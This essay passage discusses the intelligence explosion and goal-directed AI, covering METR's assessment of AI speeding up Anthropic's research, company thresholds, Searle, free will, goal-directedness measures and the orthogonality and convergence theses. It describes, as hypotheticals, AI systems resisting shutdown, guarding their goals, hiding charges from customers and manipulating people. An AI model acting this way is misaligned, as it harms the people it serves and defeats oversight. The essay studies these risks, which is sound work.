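Walsh's best argument is that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to get better at tasks. A network that learns to recognize speech does not also learn how to improve machine learning. In 2016 he could write that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves", and that people had worked hard for every advance. He compared this with human learning. People get better at a particular task with practice, but getting better at learning in general is very difficult, and measured intelligence rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

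Unlike a speech recognizer, today's systems write programs, read research papers and run experiments. These are the tasks of improving AI, so the systems don't need a separate talent for self-improvement. They may still lack the judgement to choose a good research question, in which case a person has to choose it for them.

Walsh also objected to treating human intelligence as a tipping point, since it is one position on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards. The growth model has no such tipping point, although Good's argument makes it sound as though something special happens the moment a machine surpasses its makers. In the model, AI starts by adding a little to human research, and its share of R grows. The loop becomes important when AI contributes a large part of the research, which might happen while it is still worse than people at many other things.

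### How long the growth could last

An intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks those who expect an explosion underestimate how much they are assuming. Intelligence that grew at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

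Thorstad recalls a 1960 forecast that made the same kind of assumption, in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve described earlier history well, but demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that an extraordinary growth claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that philosophers have offered only suggestive considerations.

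He is right about who has to provide the evidence. But the comparison with population also shows how much something can grow before it levels off. The number of people rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Machine intelligence could likewise level off far above the human level.

Walsh suspects that intelligence itself has limits, either physical or not yet discovered. He agrees that people are not obviously close to those limits, but adds that nobody has shown the limits to be far above us. Some problems also get harder faster than computers improve. If the work doubles with every item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. This is a good reason to doubt that any machine could solve everything, but it doesn't suggest that people would keep up with machines, because people face the same limits with slower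 brains.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley non-profit, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff interviewed researchers and saw data on computing power and training methods, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations,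 although AI companies give it free use of their models.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses an index combining a model's scores on many standard tests. Steady exponential improvement appears as a straight line on this index. Since October 2025, the line for Anthropic's models has been 1.9 times as steep as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a rate of about two years of progress at the old pace per year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

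METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

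Some of the evidence for AI's role is the timing. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became able to write code by itself for hours. She also quotes an Anthropic researcher on promising directions that emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

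In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for a previous model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. For example, an engineer who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

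People still direct the work. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, though they saw early signs that it might soon. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense has not begun at Anthropic, but AI already does some of the work of improving AI there.

METR also looked for anything likely to block further progress over the next twelve months, including shortages of data, computing power and ideas for better algorithms. It found no significant bottleneck, but its view changed several times as new information arrived, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

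Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

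That reason is plausible, and it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which are needed to estimate r. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work.

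### Other explanations for the speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently, and Rodriguez calls his objection the strongest she has seen. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that explains the jump in the scores, the underlying pace of improvement has risen only to about 1.4 times the old one.

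METR also got 1.9, using a different method. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, not just Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of its later growth was catching up. In that case, 1.9 exaggerates how fast AI research as a whole is accelerating. Or Anthropic's competitors may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

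AI capabilities have also accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research organization Epoch AI, fits several curves to past scores and compares how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI traces it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a breakthrough can speed up progress for a while even if AI does not contribute to research. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

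According to the writer Ramez Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. This needn't contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

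Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its evidence that Anthropic did not remove. That is true, but it means the public has to trust evidence it can't see. On the public evidence, some acceleration is likely, and a figure between 1.4 and 1.9 is reasonable. The claim that AI causes most of the acceleration depends much more on trusting METR.

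### Sixteen-minute tasks

Naam doubts that we can learn much about real research from tests. Forecasters often measure AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time on METR's tests. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

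Figures from employees' actual use of AI are much lower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates from test scores are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's tests implied, so the gap is widening.

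A rough calculation shows why this keeps people in charge. An eight-hour day contains thirty sixteen-minute tasks. If an AI has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one and never corrects a mistake, it will get through the whole day without an error about once in 800 attempts. Real systems notice some of their mistakes, so their chances are better, but somebody still has to check the work.

Naam's figures are good evidence that AI companies are further from full automation than the tests suggest, but weaker evidence against METR's finding. A researcher who tries ten ideas with an AI and keeps the two that work gains a lot even if the AI is unreliable, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly work this way. METR's assessment also does not cover OpenAI and Google, where Naam's data come from. He complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, and he is right that such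 records would help settle the matter.

### From a doubled pace to an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so doubling it once is not enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the pace may keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts by working out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become.

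Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. Computing power has not been growing faster than before, so the whole acceleration must come from algorithms. If each used to contribute, say, one unit of progress a year, then for the total to double from two units to four, algorithms must now contribute three. Cotra thinks algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before.

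Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If both matter equally, as in the square-root formula above, and computing power for experiments has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra ends with a rough estimate of ten times and finds it surprisingly close to the employees' own figure of twelve.

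She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. If AI systems keep improving and speed up research further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her arithmetic can also support a more cautious conclusion. To double the total pace again, from four units to eight, algorithms would have to contribute seven times as much as they originally did. By the square rule, labour would then have to be worth 49 times what it was before AI began to help, and more once the easy ideas had gone. Anthropic may reach that level, since its employees' estimates doubled within months, but each doubling of the pace takes a much larger boost than the last. The match between the estimate of ten and the polls is also weak support, because the estimate depends on several guesses and METR itself gave the polls little weight.

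In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's assessment. He is fairly sure that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but less sure that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Continued acceleration requires three links to be strong enough: better AI has to supply much more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort despite limited computing power, and that effort has to produce better AI. In the growth model, the first two links determine k and the third determines r.

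Davidson finds the link from better AI to labour much stronger than he had expected, because moderately better models did much more useful work. He is only a little more optimistic about the rest. Doubling the pace of progress with the same growth in computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing. But a bottleneck could still appear later, as in the ten-day project, which AI could speed up twofold but never threefold. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't discover them without larger training runs. He concludes that it "could go either way".

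This seems to me the right reading in substance,

 because METR measured one change of pace over one year, and both an accelerating loop and a single step up to a faster pace would fit that measurement. Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without any further acceleration, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

Other forecasters have changed their views more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These are informed opinions, but they draw on the same assessment, so they aren't independent evidence for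 it.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that take effect when their models become good enough at AI research. The thresholds depend on what a model can do or how fast AI is progressing, so a model can cross them without having any goal of its own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a level below "Critical". Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, falls short of the "High" threshold. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting Astra's rating but doubts that the company's extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

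Anthropic's threshold is "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains that a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

In August Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, so the statement was barely true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

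In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, in a document US companies file before selling shares to the public. Cotra thought it had already met the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later filing says Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company says it is evaluating the implications and has not announced how it will respond.

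## Does danger require a conscious or free will?

OpenAI and Anthropic apply their thresholds for AI research to a model whether or not it wants anything. In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his October 2014 review of Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books, John Searle argued that a computer could never turn on people of its own accord, however capable it became, because it could never really want to. Brooks and Etzioni had claimed only that nobody had yet built a machine with a will, whereas Searle claimed that no program could ever give a computer one.

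### Searle's argument

Searle had argued against thinking computers since *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with written instructions. Someone passes in a note in Chinese, and the man follows the instructions to copy out characters that form a sensible reply. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he hasn't understood a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something.

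In the review he extended this from understanding to motives. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a person adds 2 and 2, the calculation really happens in that person's mind. When a pocket calculator does it, there are only electrical changes, which count as addition because people interpret them that way.
2. So a computer doesn't become conscious by running a program, however clever the program is.
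3. Without consciousness, there are no real beliefs, desires or motives.
4. A machine that set out by itself to destroy people would need a real motive.
5. So no computer will set out by itself to destroy people.

Searle made two exceptions. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone they recognized as human. He also thought that people might one day build a conscious machine, though not by writing a program. An artificial heart pumps blood even though it isn't made of muscle, but a computer model of a heart doesn't pump any. An artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce whatever causes consciousness in a real brain.

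The philosopher Colin McGinn wrote to the magazine to praise the distinction between information that exists independently of observers and information that people project onto a machine. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) calls the point about calculators something like a semantic quibble, but takes seriously the comparison with the heart, which turns the dispute into a factual question about how much of the brain's chemistry consciousness needs. If it needs none, a computer might be conscious.

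In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objects that Searle compares a person with a spell-checking program and then draws a conclusion about every possible computer. A spell-checker obviously differs from a person, but that doesn't show that a far more complex program would also lack a mind. Chalmers, whom the same commenter quotes, holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have its consciousness and understanding, but nobody knows how to test whether he or Searle is right.

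### Whether the motive has to be real

We can judge whether AI is dangerous without settling whether it can be conscious. If Searle is right that no computer has real motives, then no computer will kill people out of malice, but one could still kill people. Searle himself allowed that a computer doesn't need to be conscious to fly an aircraft, so an unconscious computer could also fly one into a building.

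Searle anticipated this objection and asked, "Why isn't appropriate behavior enough?" He answered that it is enough for many purposes, but that people who fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence must suppose that the malice is real. This answer works against people who predict malice, but Bostrom did not predict it. As MIRI points out, Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He adds in a footnote that he thinks a machine could have true intentionality, but that the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. Searle's review does not mention either passage.

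Bill Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Russell had made a similar point to Brooks, telling him that the danger lies in the quality of a machine's decisions. In one of Hibbard's examples, a machine that acts to win people's approval finds that the easiest way is to modify the people, which it could do without disliking anyone.

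It is still natural to say that such a machine wants approval. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking. He argued that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. In the earlier example, a company assigned an AI system to cut its cloud bill. If storage prices rise, the staff don't need to read the system's code or know whether it feels anything to predict that it will look for cheaper storage. Searle would say that they are describing the machine as if it had a mind. He and Dennett disagree about what minds are, but an administrator deciding which passwords to give the system can make the same prediction on either view.

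Part of Searle's argument still holds. Predictions that a machine will take revenge or resent serving people do depend on it having real motives, because they assume that a machine that "wants" something has a human psychology. A system that merely steers towards an outcome might kill people who were in its way, but there is no reason to expect it to be cruel or to hurt them once they were out of its way.

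Searle also wrote that "what matters are the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". Hibbard thought this was backwards, but Searle was partly right. Inner workings do matter, because two systems with identical records may be pursuing different outcomes, as in the billing dashboard example. But the relevant difference is which outcome each system pursues, and Searle gave no reason to think that this depends on consciousness.

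### Free will in a Minecraft player

A defender of the volition claim could drop consciousness and say that a dangerous machine would need free will. Philosophers have a more exact account of what that would take. Christian List proposes three conditions, which ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* spells out:

- **Intentional agency.** The system's actions come from deliberate intentions, not from reflex or accident.
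- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its own states or intentions cause what it does, rather than chance or outside force.

The second condition is the obvious difficulty, since a computer's circuits settle what it will do next. List is a compatibilist, meaning he thinks free will can exist in a world governed by physical laws. According to an introduction to his work on the podcast site Preposterous Universe, he relies on the idea that the world can be described at different levels. In a chess program, for example, only one thing can happen next at the level of the circuits. At the level of chess, the program has perhaps thirty legal moves and compares them before making one. A compatibilist can say the same of a person, whose neurons also obey physical laws. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), List concludes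 that a system that passes his test has free will "in a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense".

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela thinks some AI systems already have free will in a functional sense. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) combines List's conditions with Dennett's stance to define this functional free will. The test is whether we must assume free will to make sense of how a system behaves. Martela applied it to two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He found that both met all three conditions. For the latest AI agents, he told The Debrief, "we need to assume they have free will" to understand them and predict what they will do.

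One of his two cases is fictional, so it can show what his definition implies but not what any machine does. A bigger problem is that the test seems too easy to pass. The system that plans how to cut a bill moves files in order to save money, could have signed a contract instead, and chooses by comparing the savings. It meets all three conditions, but many people would call this planning rather than free will. Martela could reply that he claims only a functional kind of freedom, but then his disagreement with the sceptics is mostly about what "free will" means.

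Martela's test also doesn't cover where a system's final goals come from. If people tell a Minecraft agent to explore, it may decide for itself to make a pickaxe, but it didn't decide to explore. Similarly, the drone may choose its route, but it didn't choose to fight the war. Etzioni had complained that AlphaGo could not decide to play a different game. An agent could pass the test and still be unable to make that kind of decision.

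Whether Martela is right that AI can have free will makes surprisingly little difference to how dangerous it is. If he is right, an AI Minecraft player has free will but is harmless, because it can act only inside a game. An armed drone can kill people even if he is wrong and it has no free will. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an account of the work by Martela's own university, Aalto, says that people now need to give AI a moral compass, but a drone would need limits on what it attacks just as much if it had no free will.

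### Where a volition could sit in a computer

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, thinks that people who expect machines to want things should say where in the computer the wanting would be. In Communications of the ACM, she looks for it in a Turing machine, the simplest general model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a set of internal states, and a table of rules that determines what the machine does next for each combination of state and symbol. In principle, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

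Hill defines an act of volition as whatever gives rise to a goal, and rejects one candidate after another:

- **A symbol on the tape.** A programmer can write "win the game" there as data, but this assumes the goal instead of explaining it.
- **A state or a rule.** Something else must have put it in the machine, and the question then becomes what that was.
- **A random change.** A flipped bit could create a new goal, but volition is supposed to be deliberate.
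- **An emergent property.** Hill thinks people project such properties onto the machine from outside, while she is asking what the machine itself wants.
- **The running process.** A Turing machine is a description of a computation, and a process that is actually running is no longer a Turing machine.

She concludes that nobody has yet explained what the machine lacks. Her example is a printer that spews out blank pages. Nobody supposes it has a drive to consume all the paper in the building.

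The search might also fail in a brain. A neuron fires because of the signals it receives, its connections came from genes and experience, and a random firing is no more deliberate than a flipped bit. If every goal must come from an earlier act of will, people face the same regress as machines. So either Hill's method can't find human volition, or people don't have volition in her sense. Either way, the search doesn't reveal a difference between people and computers.

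Hill still sees "plenty of risk" when people program goals in advance, but she sets that risk aside as a separate issue. She also observes that Bostrom, read carefully, equates having a goal with having volition. That is a fair criticism of his vocabulary, but his argument depends only on the AI having a goal.

### Measuring goals instead

If the goal is what matters, it would help to know how strongly a system pursues one. On what philosophers call the standard theory, agency is the capacity for action that can be explained by mental states such as goals. Leonard Dung, in work on artificial agency, is among the philosophers who count goal-directedness as a central part of it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by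 assuming that it acts at random:

goal-directedness = average of [ln p(action, given the goal) − ln p(action, by chance)]

Here p is the probability of the system's actual behavior under each assumption, and ln is the natural logarithm. Since a clumsy agent can also have a goal, the researchers compare the system with goal-seekers at every skill level and use the one that best predicts its behavior.

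Their example is a mouse that can run left or right, with cheese equally likely to be on either side. Suppose that it runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is then a cheese-seeker that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while chance gives each direction 50 per cent. The score is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that runs at random scores zero. The scores measure the evidence that a mouse is seeking the cheese. If a mouse runs towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that result is about seven times as probable for a fairly good cheese-seeker as for a random mouse. Ten out of ten would be 1,024 times as probable for a perfect cheese-seeker as for a random mouse. The calculation is the same for a mouse, a person or a program, and it does not require knowing whether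 any of them is conscious.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to do so by accident. Easier goals give lower scores. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents that had to cross a grid beside a cliff, and widened the target from one square to four. An agent that performed perfectly then scored lower, because more ways of moving led to the target and reaching it was weaker evidence of a purpose.

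A more serious weakness is that observers have to choose which outcomes to test. If they overlook the one a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change with circumstances. For example, the cloud system's score for lowering the bill would change once it began to hide charges. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the system lacks that goal.

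Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse in a simple maze may be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and all three goals lead to the same behaviour. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs, so an observer can't tell whether it seeks black holes or just wanders. When two mice respond to each other, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score only measures how well a formal model fits a system.

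They are probably right, but a model that fits well is still useful. Someone facing a guard dog needs to know that it will attack anyone who climbs the fence, not whether it is defending the house or its food. The choice between descriptions matters when they predict different behavior in a situation that hasn't come up yet. People worry about such situations with a powerful AI, so the objection is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a system has the goal its developers intended.

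### How hard language models try

A system can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

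(actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. Given how well the model measures, it should reach 17, but it reaches 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random picking, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

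The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They first tested what each model could do on separate parts of the job, such as estimating one block's height from measurements with random errors. Then they gave it a whole task, such as building the tallest tower or two towers of nearly equal height from three to five blocks.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, even on tasks this small. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure several times, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait of each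 model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

These models were far from the single-minded optimizers in arguments about superintelligence. That is only mildly reassuring, because all eight are now several generations old and the experiments involved only blocks. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They suggest that a model may have cut corners because its developers had also trained it to keep its answers short or finish on time. If so, a model with a low score may also be pursuing goals other than the one in its instructions.

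Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a small example of something similar. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, though nobody had asked it to collect keys, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This may be because keys are usually useful in the games and stories that language models learn from.

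Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. From this they recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's own position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with it. The method partly meets Searle's demand that people study inner processes. It could also help with the problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise, since two goals that produce the same behaviour might be represented differently inside the model. So far it has worked on one model in a toy world where the researchers already knew the goal.

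### Where a real will would matter

Consciousness and free will would still matter to questions other than how much harm a machine can do, such as whether anyone could blame it. People usually blame someone only if they think that person could have acted otherwise, and List's conditions matter for people largely because they make moral responsibility possible. If machines have no will, responsibility stays with the humans who build and use them. Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes this to be Searle's position, and compares computers to other tools that people can misuse, such as fire and nuclear reactions. A company whose software hid charges from a customer might prefer to say that the AI decided to do it. That excuse would be weak even if the AI had free will, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite without a court deciding whether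 the dog could have done otherwise.

Consciousness also matters for moral status, which means having interests that count for their own sake. As MIRI points out, hikers don't need to know whether bears are conscious to keep away from them. Deciding how to treat bears does require knowing, and the same would be true of AI. This could affect safety indirectly. If switching a system off or running thousands of copies through unpleasant tests might harm it, developers would have a moral reason to hesitate over precautions that now take only time and money.

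The hardest question is whether a system with a will could reconsider its final goals. The planner that lowers a dashboard figure compares ways of lowering it but does not evaluate whether a lower figure is worth having. A person who had spent years cutting costs might question whether the work was worthwhile, and resign. A machine that could do the same might give up a harmful goal, which would make it safer than a planner without a will. But it might also give up a harmless goal that its developers had chosen carefully. It would also need some standard for judging its goals, and Hill would want to know where that standard came from. If it came from training, the developers would have to get the standard right instead of the goal.

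## Do intelligent systems come to have goals of their own?

A machine must have final goals before it can reconsider them. If goals come with intelligence, the capability claim and the volition claim describe the same threshold, because any machine intelligent enough to overpower people would also have goals. If goals come from somewhere else, a machine could be highly intelligent and want nothing, as Pinker and Etzioni thought. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that being intelligent is different from wanting something, but he draws a more worrying conclusion.

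### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In 2012 Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis. It treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count grains of sand. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connects the thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. On this view, a very intelligent machine with that goal would use its intelligence to count sand faster and would never conclude that counting sand is pointless.

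The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a switch from this claim to a much stronger one that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, because the fact that a machine could have any goal doesn't tell us which goals it will probably have. The thesis also leaves open whether an intelligent machine must have a final goal at all.

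### The same means to different ends

Instrumental goals are easier to predict than final ones. Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off only so that it can fetch coffee, illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008, and Bostrom later named the thesis. They expected almost any intelligent system to seek resources, try to stay switched on, improve itself to better achieve its final goal, and keep that goal from being changed. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares such systems to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

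Together, the two theses explain how an assigned goal could be enough to make a machine dangerous, even without feelings or unintended goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. People ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it pursues that goal by turning the planet, along with everyone on it, into computers. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the machine's intelligence won't lead it to value the planet above the proof. If the convergence thesis is right, the planet is useful to it as material for more computers.

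The convergence thesis therefore brings the two thresholds closer together. Once a system has a final goal, it tends to gain more instrumental goals as it becomes more capable, because it can see more ways in which money or passwords would help. But neither thesis explains how a machine would get a final goal.

### Whether a superintelligence would think better of its goal

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument for danger relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out like this:

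1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

They accept both premises, but "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

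If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the second premise looks false. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count sand could decide that there were better things to do. A mind that far exceeds people in virtually every field should be able to do the same. If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence in both, the first premise looks doubtful. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go through self-play, already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

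Omohundro imagined a chess computer that looks beyond the board and realizes that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon reply that its intelligence is no longer merely instrumental. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. People who fear superintelligence, they say, expect a vastly improved AlphaGo to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find the distinction arbitrary.

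In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could have both thoughts but would reject the second as false. He imagines a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would almost certainly mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the one it has. Greater intelligence wouldn't lead it to change its goal, just as it wouldn't lead a person to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

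Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine would then give up its original goal for the sake of paperclips. Because even this decision serves the original goal, Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental and that the argument for danger needs only one meaning of "intelligence".

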